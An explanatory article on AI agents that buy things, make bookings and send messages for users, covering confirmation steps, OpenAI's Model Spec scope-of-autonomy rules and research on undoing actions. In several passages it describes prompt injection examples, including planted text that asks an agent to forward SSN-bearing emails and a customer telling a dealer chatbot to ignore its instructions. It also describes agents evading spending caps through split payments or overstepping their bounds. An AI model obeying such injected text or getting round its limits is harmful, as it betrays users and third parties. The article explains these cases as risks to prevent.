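# When AI agents spend money, make commitments and send messages for their users

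## What does it mean for an AI agent to act on someone's behalf?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment method. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about hotels in London gets text, which they can ignore. An agent can also book the room. The hotel then has a reservation in the user's name and the bank has a charge to process, though neither saw the conversation that led to the booking. Because these actions commit the user to something or affect other people, developers often make their agents ask the user for approval first, leave the step to the user, or refuse to do it.

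An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. This is usually the user, but when a business puts an agent on its website to deal with customers, the principal is the business. A third party is anyone else the agent's act affects, such as that business's customer, a seller, a clerk who reads the agent's email, or a colleague whose calendar fills up. People have long appointed other people to deal for them, and Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, from November 2026, applies this idea to shopping by comparing an agent to a person who has the user's credit card and an errand to run. The comparison is a useful start, but it doesn't explain how software that writes text can run the errand.

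### From text to act

A language model produces text. For the text to change anything outside the conversation, other software has to pick it up and run it, and that software is the harness. OpenAI (2025) describes the cycle in its Model Spec, the public document on how it wants its models to behave. It goes roughly like this:

1. A message early in the conversation lists the tools available, with a description of each and the syntax for using it.
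2. The model writes a message addressed to one of those tools instead of to the user. This message is a tool call.
3. The harness runs the call and adds the tool's response to the conversation.
4. The model takes in the longer conversation and writes again: either another call, or a closing message that returns control to the user.

When an AI agent emails a stranger, the model writes only a few lines of text, a tool call that might contain an address, a subject line and a body. The harness passes these to the user's mail server, which sends the message to the recipient's mail server, and it arrives in the stranger's inbox.

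How much a model can do depends heavily on the harness. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with an enhanced harness and 66% with the benchmark's standard one. For spending money and sending messages, the harness's position matters more. It sits between the call the model writes and the action, so it can block the call or hold it until the user has looked at it.

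A pause of this sort is a confirmation step, in which the agent shows the user the action it is about to take and waits for approval. The model can ask the user instead of making the tool call, which depends on the model's judgement. Alternatively, the harness can hold the call regardless of what the model wrote, but it must first recognise what the call does. This is easy for a tool that only sends email and much harder for a browser, where the agent works by clicks and keystrokes, and a click on "next page" has the same form as a click on "place order".

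Products are also moving toward browser work. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the Astra launch that the bottleneck had been people writing connectors (purpose-built links between a model and each application). He said an agent good enough at using a computer can fill out forms and move across web pages directly.

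The user can also give the agent standing authority by approving a whole class of acts in advance, usually with limits on amount, seller or time. OpenAI and the card network Visa announced a plan of this kind in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, a user might ask for wireless headphones under $150, with spending caps, restrictions on merchants and a threshold above which the agent must come back for approval.

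Whether a model asks at the right moment depends largely on its training. A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In the next stage, called post-training, the developer uses example conversations, ratings of the model's answers and tasks that software can score, until the model behaves like an assistant and uses its tools sensibly. The developer describes the behaviour it is aiming for in a document called a specification. OpenAI trains its models towards its specification, the Model Spec, but acknowledged in the 2025 edition that the models in its products did not yet fully match it. A newer edition, released on 29 October 2026 with OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, regrouped the guidance around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two editions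 similar in philosophy and in practice.

### Side effects, and instructions from the wrong source

A side effect is a change in the world that an agent's act causes, beyond the text it shows the user. OpenAI's list of examples includes spending money, sending emails, deleting files and new permissions to use a system. It also includes loading a web page, which can have a side effect by itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to know whether they qualify for a tax credit, and the agent finds a page that suggests an "instant" check by opening a web address with the user's social security number and income written into it. An agent that opens the address gives both to whoever runs the site, even if it never fills in a form or presses a button.

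That example is also a case of prompt injection, in which an agent treats text on a page or in an email as an instruction from its principal. Agents are vulnerable to this because the user's request and the contents of a web page both reach the model as text in the same conversation. Labels mark which text came from the user and which from a tool, and OpenAI gives tool output no authority by default, but the model has to learn in training to respect the labels, and it can fail to do so. The labels also don't protect a user who copies a web page into their own message without reading all of it.

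An attacker therefore only needs to leave text where an agent will come across it, and doesn't have to break into anyone's account. With a chatbot, the worst result is usually a bad answer, but if the agent has a mailbox and a card, the attacker may be able to send messages or buy things in the user's name.

### Four kinds of act

Most of the acts that reach past the user's own files and devices belong to one of four kinds:

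- Spending. Money leaves the user's account, once or on a schedule.
- Committing. The user comes under an obligation, with or without a payment: a contract, a restaurant booking, a promise to deliver the draft by Friday.
- Opening accounts. A company now holds the user's details, the user has a login to look after, and some set of terms applies between them.
- Communicating. This covers email, chat messages and public posts, and by now telephone calls as well: Localogy's *Can ChatGPT Handle Your Holiday Shopping List?* (2025) described a Google feature in which its Gemini assistant rings shops to ask about their products.

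These kinds of action overlap, and the overlaps cause much of the trouble. Booking a hotel room that the guest pays for on arrival makes a commitment before any money is spent. Signing up for a free trial opens an account today and leads to a charge next month. An email that says "yes, we'll take it" is both a communication and a commitment.

### A trip to London

The Model Spec gives an example in which a user asks for a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport, and tells the agent to go ahead and book everything through a saved travel account. In the reply that OpenAI recommends, the agent still stops once before booking to restate the plan with the gaps filled in (non-stop flights if possible, three nights, a total budget of $4,000, all reservations within 24 hours) and ask whether it is right. If the user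 agrees, the agent has standing authority for the trip. OpenAI uses the term "scope of autonomy" for the agreed bounds on what an agent may do, spend and access before it must ask again.

Suppose the user does agree, and the hotel chain offers a lower rate to members of its loyalty scheme. The steps might then be as follows.

| Step | What reaches someone else | When it leaves the user's control |
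| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching | Dates, route, anything else in the request | As each request goes out, though nobody owes anything yet |
| Filling a basket | The traveller's name and contact details; perhaps a short hold on a seat | When the agent submits the details; the hold lapses by itself |
| Paying | A card number or a substitute for it, and the amount | When the agent submits the order |
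| Accepting terms | Agreement to the seller's conditions | When the agent submits the form; until then the ticked box exists only in the browser |
| Joining the loyalty scheme | Name, email address, consent to the scheme's rules | When the chain's server creates the account |
| Emailing the hotel | The text of the message | When the mail server accepts it for delivery |

The agent can abandon a basket at no cost to the user, although the airline may keep a record of the visit and of whatever the agent typed. Once the airline has the order, the agent can ask for a cancellation, but whether the user gets the money back depends on the fare and the airline. Even a full refund is a compensating action, a later act that offsets the earlier one without erasing it. A consequential act is one that binds the principal or reaches a third party, and that the agent alone cannot undo. The acts in the last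 four rows of the table all meet this definition.

Paying and accepting terms have separate rows in the table, but on many sites one button does both. A user who approves "£640 to the airline" at a confirmation step has probably also accepted a change fee that the confirmation didn't show.

The budget is even less useful for the two steps that follow. A $4,000 limit settles how much the agent may spend, but not whether the user wants to join a hotel loyalty scheme, and joining might well look like good service because it lowers the bill. The limit also doesn't settle what the agent may say in the email. Asking about late check-in is harmless, but saying that the guest will need the room for two more nights could lead the hotel to hold the room and leave the user owing for it. Both messages go out through the same tool, and neither costs anything to send. Spending limits are easy to write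 down and easy for software to enforce, so they are a natural first form of standing authority, but they cover only one of the four kinds of act.

### What consumer agents can buy and send in late 2026

Agents of this kind are on general sale. OpenAI launched its own, called dots, on 29 September 2026. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 applications, keeps working after the user has left, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. When Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer tried one, it turned down a radio appearance that clashed with Newton's schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions and drafted an email to a lawyer, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free, and Meta plans to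 fund it by taking a cut of transactions, which gives the company a financial interest in how much its users' agents buy.

On 2 December OpenAI extended dots from its more expensive plans to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises, among other uses, noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less and starting a refund request once the user approves.

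Payment has moved more slowly. OpenAI's earlier checkout inside ChatGPT struggled, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint check. The card network then issues a payment token, which stands in for the card and has its own number, security code and expiry date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reported that neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card. OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time. For now, every purchase needs its own security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), although Wahba (2026), in *Black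 Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, described Wallet as though it already ran on such limits.

Google may be further along. Its "Buy for Me" feature, which began reaching US users in November 2025, buys an item automatically once it meets the user's price and brand conditions, according to *Google Buy for Me Lets Gemini Auto-Purchase* (Chen, 2026). When the feature was new, Localogy mentioned user approvals as well as set parameters, so it is unclear whether users approve each purchase or only the conditions.

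AI agents are not yet very good at shopping. Wahba reported that in autumn 2026 Visa sent 22 of them to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips, and only 57% of all the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many of the agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. Wahba also reported that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task and 23% trust it to handle the transaction.

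Some sellers will not deal with agents. Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines announced on 11 November that it would block them from booking tickets, as Constantin noted. A traveller who wants a United flight for the London trip will have to buy the ticket personally, even if the agent can arrange the hotel.

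## What do developers' specifications tell models about these acts?

A published specification helps users tell whether an agent that bought a non-refundable ticket without asking malfunctioned or did what its developer intended. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this as one of OpenAI's reasons for publishing the Model Spec. The Model Spec covers only the model, not product features such as the face or fingerprint check in ChatGPT Wallet, so a purchase that OpenAI's rules leave to the model's discretion may still need the user's approval at the checkout.

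### Agreeing the bounds in advance

Two sections of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition) deal directly with acts that change something in the world. The first is "Act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy". OpenAI reasons that an agent that asked before every step of booking a trip would be of little use, so it wants the agent and the user to agree on bounds before the work starts. These include the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the time it may take, limits on spending and access, and the points at which it must ask.

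In the London example, the agent and the user settle all this in conversation. A product's design can also set the bounds. In OpenAI's example, a coding assistant has an "auto-apply" option switched on, so when the user asks for a fix, the agent changes the code without asking again.

OpenAI wants the platform to keep the bounds in a semi-structured record, and it suggests five fields. It doesn't fill them in for the London trip, but the entries might look like this:

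| Field | Possible entry |
| --- | --- |
| allowed_tools | Booking tools for flights, hotels and ground transport |
| latest_time | 24 hours after the user approves the plan |
| max_cost | $4,000 |
| tool_constraints | Book only through the saved travel account |
| additional_details | Non-stop flights if possible; hotel near Canary Wharf |

A record like this is useful because ordinary software can check it. The harness can compare a fare with max_cost before it allows a payment, even if the model's running total is wrong. Limits on messages are harder to record this way. A list of permitted recipients could go under tool_constraints, but a limit on what the agent may promise them would probably have to go in the free-text field, where only another model or a person could apply it.

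Once the bounds are set, OpenAI's specification forbids the agent from exceeding them, even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. If the limit is $4,000 and the only sensible itinerary costs $4,150, the agent must ask the user for the extra $150. The bounds must also include a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms new ones. Any agents it delegates to work under the same bounds and must obey the same order to stop. Some activities need explicit authorisation every time, including deception, acquiring resources and creating sub-agents.

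OpenAI says all this is meant to prevent costly misunderstandings and surprises. It compares the approach to the principle of least privilege in software security, under which a program gets only the access it needs for its job. But OpenAI warns against bounds that are too narrow, because users who must approve trivial steps may get into the habit of approving everything.

### Care within the bounds

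The second section, "Control and communicate side effects", applies to what the agent does within the agreed bounds. For example, an agent with a $4,000 budget should still spend it carefully. OpenAI asks the agent to tailor each action narrowly to the user's objective and to avoid "bad surprises", meaning lasting bad outcomes that the user may not have meant to allow.

OpenAI's list of side effects includes spending money, sending emails, deleting files, changing documents on other people's systems, handing work to a sub-agent, and even generating text, because that uses the user's time and money. OpenAI does not put purchases or messages in a separate category.

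OpenAI prefers actions that the agent can easily reverse itself to those that the user would have to reverse, and it asks for extra precautions before irreversible ones. For the London hotel, this favours a room that the agent can cancel online over one that the guest must telephone to cancel, and either of those over a non-refundable rate, other things being equal. OpenAI suggests backing up the current state, doing a trial run, recording what was done and how to reverse it, and keeping the work easy for people to follow. A backup cannot undo a sent email, so a trial run is more useful, because the agent can fill a basket or write a draft and stop there.

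One of OpenAI's examples illustrates the preference. A user asks the agent to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and to delete old promotional emails. The agent proposes a safer way to do both. It will show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any, and it will archive the promotions so the user can recover them. In the bad version of the example, the agent starts unsubscribing and deleting right away.

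The agent should also consider whom it is dealing with, because even a reliable tool can be risky to use if the other party looks untrustworthy or asks for information the task doesn't need. For example, the agent should hesitate if a shop requires a date of birth to sell a pair of headphones.

Neither section requires the agent to get approval for each purchase or email. When the user's preferences are unclear, OpenAI wants the agent to ask if practical. Otherwise, the agent should make an assumption that would be acceptable across the plausible cases, while avoiding significant risks the user hasn't approved. So once the London traveller has agreed to the plan, an agent that follows the 2025 edition can buy the flights and book the hotel without asking again. This is looser than the rule in ChatGPT Wallet.

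### Messages that nobody asked for

Elsewhere in the 2025 edition, OpenAI is much firmer about messages the user hasn't asked for. If a user asks for advice about trouble with a colleague, the agent can suggest ways to raise the matter but must never write to the colleague to sort things out. More generally, OpenAI says an agent should never pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically imply, however much it seems to understand about the user's long-term interests.

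OpenAI also tells the model not to act as an enforcer of laws or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example. An agent that finds evidence of fraud in the user's mailbox must not report it to the authorities on its own initiative. This rule is contentious for a human employee and even more so for a machine, but it follows from the other rules. If the agent could decide for itself which outsiders to contact, the user could no longer rely on the agreed bounds.

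OpenAI similarly forbids the model from treating revenue for OpenAI or any other language model provider as a goal. In its example, a user on the free plan says money is tight and wonders about upgrading. The model should compare the plans and say that the free one may be enough.

When an instruction itself looks doubtful, OpenAI wants the agent to take more care and lean towards asking before it does anything that could cause loss or harm. The user may have left out a "not", given an instruction that clashes with what they otherwise seem to want, or pasted in text without reading it. In OpenAI's example of pasted text, a list of productivity tips ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward the results to a stranger. The agent drafts the email about productivity that the user wanted, points out the odd request, and sends nothing unless the user asks again.

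However, OpenAI tells the model to assume that users have roughly the goals and preferences of an average, reasonable person, and to avoid trivial questions. The traveller to London presumably wants a flight that arrives before the first meeting, and doesn't need to confirm this.

An agent may also act for a business. In one of OpenAI's examples, a car dealer's sales chatbot is authorized to offer deals from a catalogue, and a customer tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. The right answer is a short refusal. OpenAI uses the example to show whose instructions count, but it is also about commitments, since the bad reply makes the customer an offer in the dealer's name.

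### Who can switch a rule off

OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, including its own rules in the Model Spec, and higher levels override lower ones. OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a business that builds a product on its models, listed in the table as the deploying business.

| Level | Where its instructions come from | Who can override a rule at this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | The Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nobody, by any message |
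| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in a system message | OpenAI, through a system message |
| Developer | The deploying business, plus some defaults from OpenAI | The deploying business, explicitly |
| User | The user, plus some defaults from OpenAI | The user or the deploying business, explicitly |
| Guideline | Defaults from OpenAI | The user or the deploying business, explicitly or through context |

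The model's own earlier messages, like tool output, have no authority unless someone higher up delegates it.

In the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, both sections on autonomy and side effects were at root level. This was slightly odd, because OpenAI describes root-level rules as mostly prohibitions, meant to prevent catastrophic risks, physical harm and law-breaking, and to protect the chain of command. It calls its guidance on side effects a decision rubric, a list of considerations that the model should balance against other aims such as finishing the task quickly and well.

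A user in 2025 could not tell the agent to stop weighing side effects, but could easily change the result. For example, the user could say "I don't mind a non-refundable fare if it saves $200" to tell the agent which trade-off they preferred.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI moved the Model Spec section "Control and communicate side effects" from root to user level. Mowshowitz quotes the changelog line that records the move, and the line covers only that section. A user can now override this default with an explicit instruction. For example, they could tell the agent to book the cheapest option even if it can't cancel the booking, or to send follow-up emails to a list of customers regardless of how many emails that takes. Firm boundaries elsewhere in the Model Spec still apply.

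Mowshowitz regrets the change. He also reports the opinion of "Opus", apparently Anthropic's AI model, that the change makes no functional difference given what users could already do. That seems right for most purchases. For example, the outcome for the fare that saves $200 is the same under both editions.

It could matter in two situations, though. The first involves the business deploying the agent. Both the business and the user can override user-level rules, and the business has greater authority when they conflict. A travel site could instruct its agent to disregard the preference for cancellable bookings. OpenAI notes in the 2025 edition that users may not see a business's instructions, so a customer might not know that the agent had stopped favouring bookings they could cancel.

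The other involves people who are neither the user nor the business. The 2025 edition's guidance on side effects includes a preference for approaches that cause little disruption to "non-users" as well as to the user. If that preference moved down with the rest of the section, a user who waives the section gives up a protection that partly belongs to other people. It makes sense to let people take risks with their own money, but there is a weaker case for letting a user waive the agent's restraint towards the 400 strangers on a mailing list, who cannot object before the emails arrive.

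OpenAI generally prefers defaults because it wants to give users and businesses as much freedom as safety allows. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules in the new edition are still defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection. The move to user level fits that policy, though it suggests that OpenAI now regards careless side effects mainly as a risk that users may choose to run.

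The requirement that a waiver be explicit is a safeguard. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that it puts a default at user level when it doesn't want the model to drift away from it because of hints. A traveller who has approved ten non-refundable fares in a row has therefore not waived the default. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a related principle about memory in the new edition, that the model should not turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference unless the user says so. A preference that the model has inferred from context also may not override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level.

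A waiver also applies only to the model. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), for instance, describes a separate check that runs before dots act.

The new edition still has a root-level rule that the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI justified this by the need for consistent behaviour in training, testing and use. Where money is involved, a more immediate reason is that an agent that mistakes a real checkout page for a simulation can make a real purchase. Mowshowitz finds it strange that the rule mentions only side effects, since the direct effects of an action must be just as real.

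### What the 2026 edition adds

OpenAI says it made the revision because its models now take "more consequential actions in the world" and need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. Several of the additions are relevant to spending and messages.

Cornelißen describes the clearest example, in which an agent has standing authority to pay a user's bills automatically but asks before sending money to a payee whose bank details have changed. More generally, when something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be expensive, the model should either ask or state its assumption.

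Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show a model or a human reader what OpenAI wants in a difficult case. He doesn't single out the bill example, but the complaint applies to it. Changed bank details are a standard sign of invoice fraud, and any careful clerk would stop before paying. An electricity bill 40% higher than last month's, from the usual supplier and to the usual account, would have been more informative. The cause might be a cold month or a billing error, and a user who set up automatic payment did so to avoid thinking about such things.

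In another example, a user who told ChatGPT about her pregnancy in an earlier conversation asks it to write to her colleagues about changing a restaurant. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the message must not mention the pregnancy. Under the principle OpenAI calls contextual integrity, information that belongs in a private reply to the user may not belong in an email or a shared document. The 2025 list of side effects doesn't deal with this case very well. It covers sensitive data in requests to tools, but mainly because the data could reach untrustworthy destinations, and the user's colleagues are not untrustworthy.

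OpenAI also discusses a user who wants to send an angry email and may later regret it. The model can mention the possible regret and help the user think, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as the user's decision. So it can advise against sending the email, but it should leave the choice to the user, and presumably it shouldn't quietly soften the wording.

Under a new note, the model also should not get around a restriction, such as a spending limit, by delegating the work or acting indirectly. For example, if a user wants a $280 coat, an agent with a cap of $150 per purchase might find a shop that accepts payment in two parts. Each payment would be under the cap, but the agent would still have spent money that the user never agreed to spend.

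### How Anthropic and Microsoft differ

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its equivalent document a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules. It concedes that rules are more predictable, but says they can't anticipate every situation, and that a model that follows them rigidly can do harm where they don't serve their purpose. Mowshowitz likewise describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and says Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the October revision has, if anything, widened the gap.

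OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in how they handle the decision to pause. OpenAI lists ticket purchases and emails by name and supplies a form with a space for the budget. Anthropic leaves Claude to weigh the delay against the risk of going ahead. It says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking its question and moving on to something else, or making choices that are easy to reverse. But Claude should be especially careful before a potentially destructive action, since that is when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. "Destructive" describes wiping a database better than it describes booking the wrong hotel, so whether Claude stops before buying a $600 fare depends on its estimate of what the user would want.

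OpenAI's guidance on side effects also relies on weighing, as the company acknowledges, so the difference is easy to overstate. Its list of examples doesn't specify how large a purchase must be before the model should ask the user. OpenAI does add the agreed scope, which turns part of the judgment into numerical limits that software can enforce.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a report in THE Journal from the same month, Microsoft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. If an airline blocks agents, as United does, an agent that followed the draft would report that it couldn't buy the ticket rather than pose as a human customer.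 OpenAI's strict scope and its new note on indirect action would lead to much the same behavior. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so nobody can yet judge the draft by how a model behaves.

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar rules about who may relax the defaults. Anthropic lets businesses that deploy Claude adjust its behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and lets users adjust it within the limits the business leaves them. Anthropic also keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, for matters such as biological weapons, but the list does not cover ordinary purchases and emails. Under both companies' rules, a business can make an agent more or less ready to spend a customer's money, and the customer depends on the business to use that power decently.

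The two companies differ more over what an agent owes to third parties. OpenAI's commitments are fairly general. Besides the preference for not disrupting non-users, the new edition includes the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions under harm minimisation, and attention to affected people's circumstances under care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Anthropic addresses a specific case, saying that when Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing the other side's interests.

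Under Anthropic's guidance, a Claude agent haggling over a used car may keep quiet about the most the buyer would pay, but it may not invent a rival offer. OpenAI's 2025 rule on autonomy lists deception among the activities that the agent must avoid "unless explicitly authorized by applicable instructions". Read by itself, that clause could allow a buyer to authorise the invented offer, although other parts of the Model Spec might still rule it out. Anthropic's guidance is much less permissive, because it asks Claude to be honest with everyone it deals with, including the seller.

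## How do these effects differ from changes to the user's own files?

OpenAI's list of side effects includes deleting files, spending money and sending emails, all of which can go badly wrong. Software can make most changes to a user's files reversible by saving a copy first, but a saved copy can't get money back from an airline or remove an email from a stranger's inbox.

That comparison combines two separate questions: who, if anyone, can undo the act, and whom it reaches. An act that reaches other people usually needs their help to undo, though an agent can cancel a meeting invitation in a second, even after ten colleagues have seen it. An act that reaches nobody else can still be permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a photograph.

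### Who can undo an act

The agent can undo some acts by itself, such as changing a paragraph or filling a shopping basket. Undoing others needs the user's help, perhaps because the backup is on a disk in a drawer, or because a gym only accepts cancellations by telephone from the member. A third party must agree to reverse a non-refundable sale or release the user from a signed contract. Other acts are irreversible. If the agent tells a car dealer the most the buyer would pay, nobody can make the dealer forget it.

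Harness designers sometimes separate only the first group from all the rest. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an act as reversible only if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state without outside help. That excludes sending emails, posting publicly and deleting files from a remote store that the software doesn't control. The rule is sensible for a harness, which can't check whether an airline would give a refund, but it puts a published secret in the same category as a hotel room that the guest can cancel for free.

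Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes, from no effect to irreversible, and give three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists.
2. The user or agent already has the authority to write it back, without another person's intervention.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The third condition is about whether a change has reached other people. An agent can restore the old text on a web page even after a customer has read the new text, but the customer still knows what they read.

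Undo can also go wrong on the user's own files. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and someone later edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits in all four versions of the test file, while a merge removed only the agent's edit. When both edits touched the same line, the merge procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. So restoring a saved copy is safe only if the software first checks for later changes.

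### Refunds, apologies and backups

The idea of a compensating action comes from database research. A database transaction is a group of changes that the database makes completely or not at all. A long transaction can hold on to records that other users need and delay their shorter jobs. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting it into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating transactions run to amend what the finished steps did.

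The London trip works like a saga. If the agent books the flight and the hotel and then finds that the meeting has moved to Paris, it can cancel both bookings, but it can't undo all their effects. The airline may have turned away another passenger in the meantime, and the user's bank statement will show a payment and a refund.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) gives a strict definition of a reversible act that makes the difference clear. An act *a* is reversible if there is another act *a*⁻¹ such that

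exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

In words, doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as if neither had happened. Restoring a backup of a private file meets this definition if nobody has seen or built on the changed version. A refund doesn't, even if the user gets back every cent, because it is a second event that compensates for the first. An apology for a rude email is even further from meeting the definition, since the recipient now has two messages to think about. Pat Helland, who writes about large databases, calls compensating transactions in general "apologies", according to *Link Wars* (2026).

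A compensating action, meaning one taken to undo or make up for an earlier act, can have consequences of its own. An agent that emails the wrong client and then writes to apologise has contacted that client twice, and the apology may admit fault on the user's behalf. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a policy authorising an act should also implicitly authorise the action that compensates for it. That seems right for cancelling a hotel room within the free period, but most users would probably want to read an apology before the agent sends it.

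### Building undo into agents

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the result of an agent's action than to check the proposed code beforehand. Their harness therefore lets the agent act first, as long as the user can undo the result or has limited the possible damage.

For files and databases, GoEX offers two ways to undo a change. The harness can save earlier states with Git, a version-control program, or hold a database transaction open until the user accepts the result. Alternatively, the model writes a second operation that should reverse the first, and the harness tests the pair on an isolated copy. For online services, the harness looks up the reverse operation in a table. If the table has none, the model writes one, and the harness records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong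 at most once, which may be tolerable for renaming folders but not for a wire transfer.

GoEX can't undo a sent email, so it falls back on "damage confinement", which means restricting what the agent can access. For example, a user might let it read email but not send any. The implemented version is cruder. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and unlocks only that one. A request that mentions Slack, the workplace messaging service, doesn't give the agent access to the user's bank, but the agent can still send the wrong thing on Slack. Patil and colleagues' running example is an assistant that sends a sensitive email to the wrong person, and checking the result afterwards can't prevent that mistake.

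They also give deleting a Slack message as an example of undo. Waghmare and Sufi, however, class messages meant for outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. Their classification is safer for an agent, because the agent usually can't tell whether anyone has read the message.

Later systems have borrowed more directly from sagas. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that works out a compensating action for each step when it plans a task, and runs those actions in reverse order if something fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the compensating operation, and the model can make one up. Other projects restore an earlier state instead. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent's context and its working environment to a checkpoint, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt for the agent to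 use.

If the harness restores an agent's context to a point before it paid for a flight, the agent may pay again. The first payment still stands because the airline's records were not restored. ACRFence, a system that Waghmare and Sufi cite, keeps a separate record of irreversible effects to restrict such repeats.

A lost message can cause the same problem without any rollback. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task twice, identically except that in one run the server carried out the agent's request but the confirmation never arrived. The agents completed 83.54% of the ordinary runs. Of the tasks they could do normally, they completed 46.72% correctly when the confirmation went missing. With a harness that simply tried again, 53.33% of trials ended with a duplicate effect, such as a second charge.

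The standard remedy is to attach a key to each request so that the server can recognise a repeat. With keys, duplicate subscription renewals fell from 60% of trials to none, and duplicate wire transfers from 35% to none. But keys only work if the server checks them. In five tasks the servers didn't, and every trial produced a duplicate with or without keys. The main study used two small open models, but tests on commercial models found the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault. Even a better model can't make a seller's server check for repeats.

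Research on undo is also fairly limited. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any way to roll back.

### Ten acts, two questions

The table applies both questions to ten ordinary acts. The last column uses the earlier definition of a consequential act as one that binds the principal or reaches a third party, and that the agent alone cannot undo.

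| Act | Who can undo it? | Whom does it reach? | Consequential? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing a private file under version control | The agent | Nobody else | No |
| Deleting a private file with no backup | Nobody | Nobody else | No, though it is final |
| Saving a draft email | The agent | Nobody else | No |
| Filling a basket | The agent | The seller, slightly | No |
| Buying a refundable ticket | Nobody exactly; the airline has agreed in advance to return the money | The airline and the card company | Yes |
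| Buying a non-refundable ticket | Nobody exactly; the airline may return the money if it chooses | The airline and the card company | Yes |
| Starting a free trial that renews | The user or agent can cancel before the renewal date; after that, a refund may need the seller's consent | The seller, which now holds the user's details | Yes |
| Sending an email | Nobody | The recipient and anyone who gets it second-hand | Yes |
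| Posting in public | Nobody; the agent can delete the post but not what people remember or copied | Anyone | Yes |
| Signing a contract | The other party must usually agree to end it | The other party | Yes |

The free trial is unusual because it becomes harder to undo over time. On the first day, the agent can cancel it and the user owes nothing. If the agent finishes the task without recording the renewal date, the user may first learn of the charge from a bank statement. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that led to it, partly so that someone can trace and compensate for it later.

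Many email services offer an "undo send" button, which works by holding the message for a few seconds. The button can only stop a message before it reaches the recipient. A harness could use the same method, with a longer delay for messages that aren't urgent.

### Where the line gets difficult

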